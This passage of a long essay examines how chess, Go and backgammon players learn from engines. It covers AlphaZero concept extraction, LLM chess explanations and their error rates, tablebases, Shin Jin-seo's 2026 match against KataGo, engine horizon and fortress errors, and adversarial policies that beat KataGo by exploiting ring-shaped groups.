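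Suppose a layer has three activations, which after one move are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (4, 3, 1) on the rejected line. The direction (0, 1, 0) scores the preferred line higher, 5 to 3, so it could be the reason for the preference, while (1, 0, 0) scores it lower, 2 to 4, and is ruled out. One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, and a single comparison would leave a vast number of possible directions. They narrowed these down by requiring the preferred line to keep the higher score all along the line, and by adding rejected lines that branched off at later moves. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the ordering.

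### Choosing what to teach

Most of the directions were useless for teaching because they represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers tried several ways of removing them.

First, they started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The versions differed in what AlphaZero had learned late in training, which was probably not elementary.

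They then tested whether another engine could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected example positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the condition. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

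Finally, they tested for novelty. They collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and kept only the concepts whose directions the activations from AlphaZero's games reproduced better. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts still left. Out of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would have survived both filters.

The novelty test measures only what happens in AlphaZero's network when it processes human games. A grandmaster may well have had an idea without playing it often enough for the test to detect it. The researchers acknowledge that the concepts combine elements humans already knew, and say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combined them.

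It is also unclear how far each concept is a single, distinct idea. A student engine trained on examples of one concept improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even on random test positions. The examples were evidently useful for training, but some of the benefit was not specific to the concept.

### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

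| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the scores as 38 and 44 per cent.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average can't produce a standard error below about 0.3. At 0.3, the average gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the result is much less certain than the paper's figure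 suggests.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. AlphaZero's solutions tend to be quiet moves that a strong player would find odd. After studying a dozen of them, a grandmaster could score better by distrusting the natural move, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players routinely search for non-obvious ideas and so are harder to influence this way. This is a fair point about their ordinary analysis, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because these players had just learned to expect strange answers to the puzzles. Testing each player on some concepts they had not studied would have been a simple control. If those scores had also risen, that would have shown the improvement was general.

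A puzzle illustrating one concept shows how much the players could have understood. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 first. Black attacks it with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3. White has taken two moves to get there, but Black's pawn now stands on h6, which leaves the black king weaker. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and get the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

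This is a good reason, and a player can check it by moving one pawn. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to d2, partly to prepare the advance of a pawn in front of its own king. That idea also makes sense once someone has pointed it out. The connection between the two puzzles is much less clear, and the researchers don't find it obvious either. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, which would fit many chess games. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

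The experiment did not really give the players AlphaZero's reasons, because the researchers deliberately avoided verbal explanations and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. The players saw positions, moves and continuations, much as Lizzie's users do, but the researchers had chosen examples that went together. A professional who reviews a game with an engine gets whatever positions happened to occur. If the players' improvement was real, it suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot.

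The grandmasters also could not try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, as Lizzie's users can with their engine. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this in future work, along with more study time and more players.

### Putting engine moves into words

Human teachers explain moves in words, and players miss this when they learn from engines. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand said in 2026 that people can still disagree with an engine but have lost the ability to explain why. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) quote him in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, which tested whether a language model could turn an engine's plan into useful advice.

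For each of 100 chess puzzles, the researchers had Stockfish work out the best moves against up to three replies at each turn. A language model then described this plan in ordinary English. To test the description, the researchers gave it to a player, who then tried to solve the puzzle. At each turn they tried up to three strong replies, not just the main line, and continued with the one the player answered worst, so that vague advice could not succeed by luck.

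In the automated tests, the players were themselves language models, much weaker at chess than Stockfish. They did better with a description than without one, and usually better still with the plan as a bare list of moves and replies, because the descriptions left out details. Giving them only the names of the relevant ideas, such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) or king safety, usually helped very little, since a player who knows that a puzzle involves a fork still has to find it.

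These results show how well a player can follow advice while reading it, but not what the player would remember the next day. Even if a list of moves helps most during a puzzle, it could easily be the worst preparation for a different one. Cui and colleagues also tested human players and report that descriptions are promising for people too. But they warn against relying on language models as substitutes for humans, so the ranking of moves above words may not hold for people.

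False explanations are also of little use to a student. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, asked language models to act as chess instructors and explain a move to an intermediate player. They split each explanation into small claims and had another model check them with chess software. According to one explanation, a queen move centralised the queen, attacked a bishop and prepared the queen's entry along an open file. The queen was in the centre, but it didn't attack the bishop, and a pawn blocked the file.

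Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 22 per cent of its checkable claims wrong across 325 positions. The other models' error rates ranged from about 11 per cent to more than 55 per cent. When GPT-5.4 could consult Stockfish and look up facts about the board, its error rate fell to 9.2 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but an intermediate player would have trouble catching the errors that remain, since models go wrong especially often in long sequences of moves.

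For some of the positions, the researchers also had lists of the points expert annotators had made. GPT-5.4 covered about 44 per cent of these points, with or without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools did best, covering 61 per cent. The lists don't include every sound idea, so a model could lose marks for a good explanation the annotators hadn't thought of. Still, models evidently don't learn which facts matter by looking them up. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) found a similar weakness in commentary on whole games. Two of the systems it tested wrote two or three sentences about every move, whether it was routine or a critical sacrifice.

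### Whose reasons are they?

An explanation of a move may be true without being the reason the engine chose it. In the bishop puzzle, a commentator could truthfully say that the move to g5 develops a piece, but the move to e3, which AlphaZero rejected, also develops a piece. That explanation would therefore teach a student nothing about why AlphaZero chose g5 over e3.

Hebbar and colleagues tested whether claims about a position match the board. Without tools, the models in their study had only the position and the move, so they couldn't have been reporting an engine's reasons. They came up with arguments for or against the move but could not reliably tell sound moves from mistakes, so a fluent justification is not evidence that a move is good.

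Cui and colleagues came closer to testing the engine's reasons, because they asked whether a description leads a player to the engine's moves. But a player can find the right move for the wrong reason. For example, someone who believed that bishops always belong on g5 would solve the first puzzle.

A stricter test is to change the feature that the explanation mentions, as players do when they study refutations. The explanation of the bishop move has passed a similar test, since the queen sacrifice fails without the pawn on h6. Anyone with an engine can test a comment by a language model or a grandmaster in the same way. If a player can keep using a reason to predict the engine's choices in new positions, the reason is useful whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it. Baker and Fan's explanation of the early 3-3 invasion is useful in this way.

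## When did following an unexplained move pay off?

Players can gain by following an engine move they can't explain if they have other good reasons to trust it. In the cases where this worked, those reasons ranged from mathematical proof to little more than the engine's reputation.

### Proven moves in chess endings

Players have the best grounds for following an unexplained move when it comes from a tablebase. To build one, a program lists every arrangement of a small set of pieces. For king and queen against king, symmetry means the program needs to consider only ten of the 64 squares for the lone king. The other king can then stand on at most 60 squares and the queen on 62, which gives about 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, including a few hundred that are illegal or duplicates.

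The program then works backwards. It marks the positions where Black is in checkmate, then those where White can give checkmate at once, then those where every Black move allows this, and so on. When it can mark no more, the remaining positions are draws. No step involves an estimate. Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings, or about 424 trillion positions.

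A tablebase can contain programming errors. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wrote that the only known way to validate one was to build another from scratch and compare the two. They were doing this for two bishops against a queen. When they moved their existing programs to a new computer, they found discrepancies that took five months to debug.

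Tablebases have overturned some expert opinions and confirmed others. Theorists generally regarded two bishops against a knight as a draw until 1983, when the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a tablebase showing that the bishops usually win. But tablebases confirmed every detail of two statements about two knights against a pawn that the endgame expert Troitzky published in 1934.

Even a proven move is best only by some definition. One tablebase may count the moves to checkmate and another the moves to the next capture, which can lead to different winning moves. Thompson's result also does not account for the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Two bishops against a knight is among the small endings most affected by this rule. Players need to know whether a tablebase's "win" takes it into account.

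### Trying to turn proof into rules

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, and Hayes-Michie hoped to build programs that would find concepts in a tablebase and teach them to human experts. They thought it dangerous to automate work such as air-traffic control with rules that people couldn't read, and chose to practise on chess endings because it was cheap.

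The first ending was two bishops against a knight. John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied it and then took a test on it. He mastered at least part of the ending, but not all of it. This is a modest result for a leading specialist, given that the ending has only five pieces and every answer was available to him.

They then moved to two bishops against a queen, an endgame with about a hundred million positions that they considered even harder to understand. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest solutions in the tablebase and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked that nobody use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the complexity had awed the grandmasters. Some of the ten who didn't reply may just have been busy, so the reluctance of the three who did is better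 evidence that the problem was hard.

A program could already produce rules for identifying won positions if researchers labelled examples as won or not won and described each by a list of features, such as whether the knight stood in a corner. The program would find a series of questions about those features that separated the two groups. But nobody knows which features to list for an ending they don't understand, so the project turned to programs that generated intermediate concepts themselves. Michie and Hayes-Michie reported very good progress with this approach. A concept that sorts positions correctly may still be useless to a player, who has to recognise it at the board and know how to act on it.

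Without such concepts, players get less from a tablebase than they might expect, given its certainty. They can't consult it during a game, so they have to remember its moves. If the defender has only two sensible replies at each turn, a 20-move win has about a million lines (2<sup>20</sup>), although many of them will reach the same positions. An engine with access to the tablebase can follow a win lasting more than 500 moves by looking up each position as it arises. Human players can look positions up when they analyse the game afterwards, and they can memorise wins that are short enough.

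### An opening move in backgammon

Backgammon players started taking moves from a neural network more than 20 years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself, and described it in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). After 1.5 million training games, a late version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by only one point over 40 games. TD-Gammon was about as good as the best human players, so they had less reason to defer to it than Go players now have with KataGo.

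TD-Gammon changed how experts play some opening rolls. With a 4 and a 1, they had traditionally used the 1 to put a single checker on a valuable point near home. They could secure the point on the next turn unless the opponent hit the checker, which would then have to start again from the far end of the board. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate its two rearmost checkers. Tesauro reported that most experts had switched to this move.

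They could hardly have learned from their own results whether they were right to switch. Suppose the new play is better by 0.02 points a game, and the result of a single game typically varies by about 1.3 points around its average. This opening roll comes up in one game in 15, and each player has it in half of those, so after 3,000 games a player would have used the new play about 100 times. The average result would still be uncertain by 1.3/√100 = 0.13 points, more than six times the new play's advantage.

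Simulation solved this problem. In what backgammon players call a rollout, a program plays the same position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and averages the results. With 10,000 games, the uncertainty in the same example falls to 0.013 points. Tesauro's rollouts supported TD-Gammon's choice.

These rollouts weren't fully independent evidence, because TD-Gammon also played the moves in them. If it handled one kind of position badly, plays leading to it would look worse than they were. But mistakes by both sides partly cancel out, and later, stronger programs still choose TD-Gammon's play for this roll. Experts could also adopt the play without relearning the rest of the game, because after one turn they were back in familiar kinds of positions.

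### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Go has no dice, so a player can memorise much longer sequences. Shin Jin-seo had memorised many of them when he played KataGo in July 2026, in a series marking ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose a two-stone handicap because no human could win an even game and he thought three stones would give him the advantage.

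Even with a two-stone handicap in his favour, Shin Jin-seo put his chances at about 10 per cent, according to Chosun Ilbo. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that KataGo had dominated practice games against professionals at that handicap, and had often won after giving them three or four stones. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards. The dates and scores below are from International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

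| Game, with two handicap stones for Shin | Shin's opening | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on 17 July | Preparation that KataGo sidestepped with its second move | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2, on 19 July | Memorised joseki | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3, on 21 July | A move he had not studied | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The Korea Times called Shin the first human to beat KataGo in an official match under the tournament's handicap. Amateurs had already beaten Go engines in unofficial games, so reports that simply call Shin's win the first by a human are wrong.

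In game 1, KataGo's second move approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but he told Son that it made a month of preparation useless. The broadcast estimate of Shin's chances started at 99 per cent and began to fall sharply around move 70. It favoured KataGo for the first time just after move 100, when Shin tried to split two groups of white stones. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower-right corner. Shin had started with an 18.5-point lead, but he was 28.8 points behind when he resigned.

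In game 2, Shin changed his reply to KataGo's first move and placed a stone on the 4-4 point in the lower-right corner. KataGo immediately invaded at the 3-3 point, the move AlphaGo had made popular. Shin could have finished the sequence more simply, but he chose a complicated line that he knew. According to International Business Times Australia, the players reached move 53 in about five minutes, with a quarter of the board settled. Shin said afterwards that he had expected another irregular move and was relieved to get a large joseki instead.

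Professionals had been studying the joseki for years and knew most of its variations, so this was not blind trust. But Shin didn't need to work out the reasons again during the game, and the time he saved helped him later. When a fight broke out in the centre, he could either connect his stones safely or cut through a large white group. He cut, and told Korea JoongAng Daily that he had seen from the clock that he had time to spare and would not have cut otherwise.

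The cut, at move 160, increased his lead in points while slightly lowering his estimated chance of winning, since it made the game more complicated. KataGo's counterattack then brought the estimate down to 89 per cent. Shin found his way through and won by 4.5 points, still with the benefit of two handicap stones. (Korea JoongAng Daily puts the cut at move 102, but Kyunghyang Shinmun gives 160, which fits better with reports that he was comfortably ahead past move 150.)

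A rough calculation suggests that the memorised joseki helped Shin win, but that he also needed a lot of good play afterwards. Over the whole game, he gave back 14 of the 18.5 points he started with. If he lost nothing during the first 53 moves, he lost those 14 points over about 119 moves of his own, or 0.12 points a move. At the same rate, he would have lost another three points over his 26 opening moves and still won narrowly. The calculation leaves out the time he saved and the trouble KataGo might have caused in the quarter of the board that the joseki had already settled.

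Game 3 makes it hard to credit the whole series to memorised engine moves. KataGo began with a different corner move, which Shin had often seen in practice. He knew a reply that usually led to similar games in which he did very well, but after thinking for almost two and a half minutes, he played something else. He said after the game that he had wanted a new path and had taken one that KataGo presumably knew and he did not. He told Chosun Ilbo that he hadn't wanted to win the same way as in game 2.

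He then avoided large fights. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the game, said Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple. According to The Korea Times, Shin's estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent. He won by 11.5 points with his two-stone handicap, so he gave back seven points of his head start, half as many as in game 2. He did this with an opening he hadn't memorised and at least one move he knew was not the best.

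Training with engines may still have helped Shin a great deal in game 3, because he had spent years learning from them which positions were good. Park thought that without ten years of training with AI, humans would have struggled even with three stones. Chosun Ilbo reports an estimate that offers some support for this view, that the 2016 AlphaGo would need three stones to play today's KataGo on equal terms. If that is right, Shin, who took two, may now be stronger than the engine that beat Lee. But he had far more time than KataGo, and three games are too few to establish his level.

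### Copying an engine during a game

Shin had to rely on his own judgement once a memorised line ended. Cheating is the purest test of blind trust, because a player with an engine at hand can follow it from move to move without preparing, remembering or understanding anything.

The 13-year-old professional who confessed to using an engine was playing a top 33-year-old professional in the round of 32 of a tournament with $175,000 in prize money. The match was held online because of the pandemic, and she played so well that people on Go forums began to suspect her.

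Shin and colleagues found that her average Human-AI Gap in that match was less than half her usual one. The gaps over her first 50 moves added up to about 51 points of estimated win rate, compared with nearly 118 at her usual average. Her chance of winning did not fall by nearly as much as these totals, because her opponents also made mistakes.

The improvement came mostly from avoiding bad moves. Her median gap was 0.60 points in the match where she cheated and 0.75 in the others, so her typical move was only slightly better. But the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the gaps, was 2.13 in that match and 4.30 in the others. She could have produced this pattern by copying every move or by consulting the engine only when the position became difficult, and the figures don't show which she did. Her average gap in that match was still above zero, perhaps because she sometimes chose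 her own moves or because her engine gave different results from the one the researchers used.

This is a single match, and 50 moves from one game are not independent tests because they share an opponent and an opening. Still, nobody doubts that a professional who copies a superhuman engine will play better, and many people have been tempted to do so. Shin and colleagues cite Chess.com figures showing that in 2020 the site was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating and had caught 42 grandmasters over its history. Those grandmasters apparently chose to follow an engine's advice even though they knew far more than most people about how to question it.

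### What the successes have in common

Apart from the cheat, the players who gained most from copying could expect to use the same move again. Every backgammon player will have to open with a 4 and a 1, and Go players face a 3-3 invasion in many games, so learning the right move is worth hours of study. Few chess players will ever have to win with two bishops against a knight, so most have little reason to learn even a proven method.

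The players also knew how to continue. In backgammon, they needed to know only one turn before ordinary skill was enough. Shin had to remember 26 of his own moves in game 2, along with the answers to whatever else KataGo might have played. The cheat could consult the engine again at every turn. A player who remembers only the first move of a long tablebase win will probably draw, even though that move is proven to be best.

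Finally, players could find out fairly quickly whether the move worked. Game results are enough to show a large difference, as when Shin lost to players who had studied engines before he did. For small differences, players need a faster test than their own games, such as rollouts or a home engine. An engine's evaluation is less independent evidence than a win, but players can get it the same evening.

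These conditions come from cases that turned out well, so they may be common among failures too. To know how reliable they are, someone would have to collect engine moves that players adopted, including those they later dropped, and count how often each condition held. Game 1 suggests that the first condition matters. Shin had probably never prepared better for an opponent, but he lost the benefit of that preparation after one unfamiliar move that he thought was slightly bad.

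## When was the engine itself wrong?

Shin Jin-seo's preparation for game 1 was useless because KataGo avoided it. Preparation can also fail because it contains a mistake. In Vladimir Kramnik's 2004 loss to Peter Leko, the mistake seems at first to have come from an engine.

### Kramnik's unfinished check

Kramnik was defending his world chess title in a 14-game match, and the score was level before game 8. Playing White, he quickly played moves he had prepared at home. On move 24 he gave up his queen for a rook, and on move 25 he captured a pawn on a6, which left his pawn two steps from becoming a queen.

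Leko, who had been short of time for several moves, replied 25...Qd3, bringing his queen deep into White's position. If Kramnik had pushed the pawn, he would have promoted it to a queen with check on move 30, but been checkmated on move 33. He moved his king instead. Leko sacrificed a bishop and a knight and won a rook, and Kramnik resigned in a lost position on move 32.

The New York Sun's *Homework* blamed the computer for misjudging the position after the capture on a6. Its notes say that computer analysis "proves" White is winning there because the position is too complicated for a computer. The article doesn't name the engine or give its score. ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004) suggests otherwise. According to Mig Greengard, who was commentating, the engine Fritz found the refutation in 20 seconds. It had trouble at first with the line in which White gets a new queen, but resolved it after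 a few minutes.

Kramnik's own account suggests that the engine wasn't given enough time to find the problem. In an interview translated in ChessBase's *What did Vladimir say?* (2004), he said his team found the idea behind 22.axb5, the move that led to this line, just before they left for the game, too late to check it with the computer. He saw 25...Qd3 at the board before committing himself, but decided that he couldn't be losing if the computer had checked the line.

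He told New in Chess much the same in an interview reprinted in ChessBase's *Vladimir Kramnik* (2005), adding that the team had done some analysis, which seemed to favour White, and that he thought 25...Qd3 led only to a draw by repeated checks. He also deliberately played fast to keep Leko under pressure. According to The New York Sun, he could still have drawn by repetition after 22.axb5 with 23.Qd1.

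The engine may have shown a favourable score after too short a search, but Kramnik had found the critical move himself and dismissed it because he wrongly believed someone had done a computer check. Kasparov had made a similar mistake when he resigned a drawn position against Deep Blue.

### Threats beyond the search

Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, suggested to Greengard how a team could miss something that Fritz finds so easily. He thought the team must have checked dozens of lines and may have stopped this one before the capture on a6, because the next moves were forced. From that position, an engine might take a very long time to find the problem.

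In the line with the new queen, checkmate comes 17 half-moves after the capture on a6, but 24 half-moves after the position in which Kramnik had to choose his 22nd move. If Fritz needed 20 seconds to find the mate from the later position, and each extra half-move doubled the time, it would need 20 × 2<sup>7</sup> = 2,560 seconds, or about 43 minutes, from the earlier one. A player who let it run for five minutes might see a favorable score and no sign of danger.

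An engine has to stop searching somewhere, and if it stops one move before a disaster, it evaluates the position as if the disaster weren't coming. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The engine may also choose pointless moves that delay a loss just until it falls beyond the end of the search.

Chess engines have mostly overcome this problem, at least for attacks of this length. Stockfish can now search 50 half-moves deep, twice as far as Kramnik's team needed. But it discards so many alternatives that it could still miss a threat that begins with an absurd-looking move. Neural engines can miss threats for a similar reason, and AlphaGo probably did when it barely searched Lee Sedol's move 78.

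### Ladders in Go

Go beginners learn early to read ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Each time the defender extends the group, the attacker blocks it and leaves it one move from capture. The group dies if the chase reaches the edge of the board, but it usually escapes if it runs into another of the defender's stones on the way, and the attacker is left with a position full of weaknesses.

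A ladder can last for dozens of moves, but a human can follow it easily because each side has only one sensible move at a time. A neural network has to judge the result from the starting position, where the stone that decides it may be on the far side of the board. Search can correct the network, but only by following the ladder to its end, and it has many other moves to examine.

KataGo's developer dealt with ladders by having ordinary code work out which stones they would capture and give the network the answer as part of its input. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, count this among the changes that protect KataGo from known weaknesses of earlier Go networks. It's a good solution, but it was possible only because someone already knew about the weakness.

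### Blocked positions in chess

A chess player who is far behind in material can sometimes build a fortress, a position the opponent can't break into. Engines may count the extra material as an advantage even though it is useless.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) tests engines on artificial positions. In one, White has a king and seven pawns, while Black has a king, seven pawns, five rooks and a bishop. By the usual count, Black's extra pieces are worth 28 pawns. But the position is a trivial draw, because the pawns are locked together across the board and Black's own bishop, which can't move, blocks the rooks' only way round. No real game could reach this position, since Black would have had to promote three pawns to get five rooks but is missing only one.

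Engines also misjudge fortresses in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a lost position against Stockfish. Stockfish still scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99 per cent, but the game ended in a draw.

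More search helps less here than with the horizon effect. If the side with extra material can't make progress, every line the engine examines ends in another position with the same extra material and the same high score. The 50-move rule would eventually correct the score, but the draw is 100 half-moves away, and a single pawn move restarts the count.

Leela evidently handled this fortress better, using a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained that network themselves and chose the game as an illustration, so it doesn't show how reliably Leela recognises fortresses. Training on positions rescored by Leela may have improved Stockfish's handling of fortresses too, but this is a guess. Errors in blocked positions are probably the type that chess players should still watch for. Players can often check for one by asking where the stronger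 side could break through. If the principal variation only shuffles pieces back and forth, the engine may not have found a breakthrough.

### An opponent that beats only engines

People knew about horizons, ladders and fortresses because engines had made mistakes with them in play. Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses that nobody had noticed. They trained a second program, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. Unlike an engine learning by self-play, the adversary was rewarded only for beating this one opponent, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's inner workings and could make only legal moves.

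The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search, by getting it to pass too early. Go players could fairly call these wins a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules KataGo was using count dead stones left on the board, so KataGo lost on points.

The researchers therefore prevented KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. This one won by capturing stones. KataGo would end up with a large group in the shape of a ring, treat it as safe when it wasn't, and lose the whole group at once. The adversary needed about 14 per cent of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. These are its results against the version of KataGo without the passing rule:

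| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

By the researchers' estimate, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 playouts. Ten million take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search clearly helps, but not nearly enough to make KataGo safe at any speed a player would use. (With only 50 games, the last two figures could easily be off by ten percentage points.)

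The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. A single rating for each player can't describe these results, because ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will also tend to beat a weak one.

### Pelrine's nine stones

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. On a public Go server he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 playouts per move.

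Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically anyone. Pelrine could win only because the bot misevaluated what was happening to its largest group.

Other people have since used the weakness to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Different teams trained these engines separately, yet they shared a serious error. Agreement between two engines is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, which matters when someone checks a move with a second engine, as AI Sensei did with AlphaGo's move 37. But the adversary itself did much worse when it played engines it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

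Nobody has fully explained why the engines misevaluate rings. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. KataGo's network processed them similarly until its 26th layer, where a few groups of activations diverged sharply. This suggests that the ring itself causes the error, but it doesn't explain why the network misevaluates it.

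KataGo's developer suspected that the type of network was at fault. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, so it may have learned a way of judging a group's safety that works locally but fails when the group is large.

### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 playouts per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 playouts per move, still by capturing rings.

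In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included more positions and had run for longer. The second was nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the latest KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which doesn't have to build up its representation of the board from neighbouring points. With enough search, the transformer reached roughly the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

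None of the defences held against an adversary trained to beat it:

| Engine | Playouts per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer engine | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries exploited rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human who has learned to handle one has no trouble with the others, but the engines had to learn each variation almost from scratch. The transformer's failure also counts against the developer's explanation, although a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play is the cause. An engine that plays only against a copy of itself may never learn that its rings are weak, because its opponent can't exploit them.

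They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. Another adversary beat the December 2023 KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 playouts. It got KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from capturing back. KataGo's input marks moves that this rule forbids, much as it marks ladders, so including a relevant fact in a network's input doesn't guarantee that the network will use it well. This adversary did much worse when KataGo searched more.

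The defences did help. After the nine rounds, one adversary that started afresh won 81 per cent of games at 512 playouts but only 4 per cent at 4,096. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go engine safe, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less computation. They also suggest training engines against a varied population of opponents, or letting them adapt during an attack.

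The last KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and a newer one may well be harder to beat. Shin's match in July 2026 is little evidence either way, since he won with two handicap stones and fairly ordinary Go. A fairer test would be to train a new adversary against the current network. It would be rash to assume that the weakness is gone until such an adversary has failed.

### A confident number

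An engine's win-rate estimate generally doesn't become more cautious in a strange position. In the games KataGo lost to Wang and colleagues' adversary, its estimate of its own chances was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. Stockfish's evaluation of the fortress was similarly confident. AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for eight moves after its mistake against Lee.

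An engine can show the same 99 per cent whether it has learned from thousands of similar positions or applied a rule where the rule fails. Players can sometimes spot a problem when the estimate is unstable. In some of the lost games, KataGo's estimate swung wildly before it settled, and KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search. A player with doubts can therefore run the engine for longer, but the estimate may still be wrong even if it stays steady.

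### Did players lose anything?

Players who follow engines can argue that these failures hardly affect them. Wang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019. Many professional games are broadcast with an engine's estimate on the screen. If dangerous rings were common in these games, viewers would have seen a 99 per cent chance of winning turn into a loss within a move or two, and someone would surely have asked why.

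Even a complete failure does little harm on average if it is rare enough. Suppose that one game in 1,000 contains such a position, and that the engine's advice there turns a certain win into a certain loss. That would lower a player's chance of winning by an average of 0.1 percentage points per game. The improvement in professionals' openings since AlphaGo raised their chance of winning by about 18 points by move 60 against an opponent who hadn't improved. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, but the conclusion would hold even if the rate were much higher.

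This reply works very well for Go players who study at home. They don't pick up the engine's blind spot, because even amateurs can see during a game that a ring is in danger. An opponent who tried Pelrine's method on them would be playing badly.

An engine's average accuracy over all games can mislead chess players, because their opponents choose positions deliberately. A player who finds a fortress that Stockfish misjudges can steer the game towards it, knowing that the opponent's preparation probably stopped at an engine score that looked comfortable. It is unclear how often this happens, since players have good reason to keep such discoveries secret.

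KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups is most dangerous to cheats who copy its every move during a game, because they copy its mistakes too. A suspicious opponent who knew Pelrine's method could beat them with it.

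## When was the engine right and the player who followed it still worse off?

A player can also lose after playing the engine's move even when it is the best on the board. The engine's win-rate estimate is based on the game continuing with play like its own, but some good moves are much harder for a human to follow up than others.

### Five exact moves

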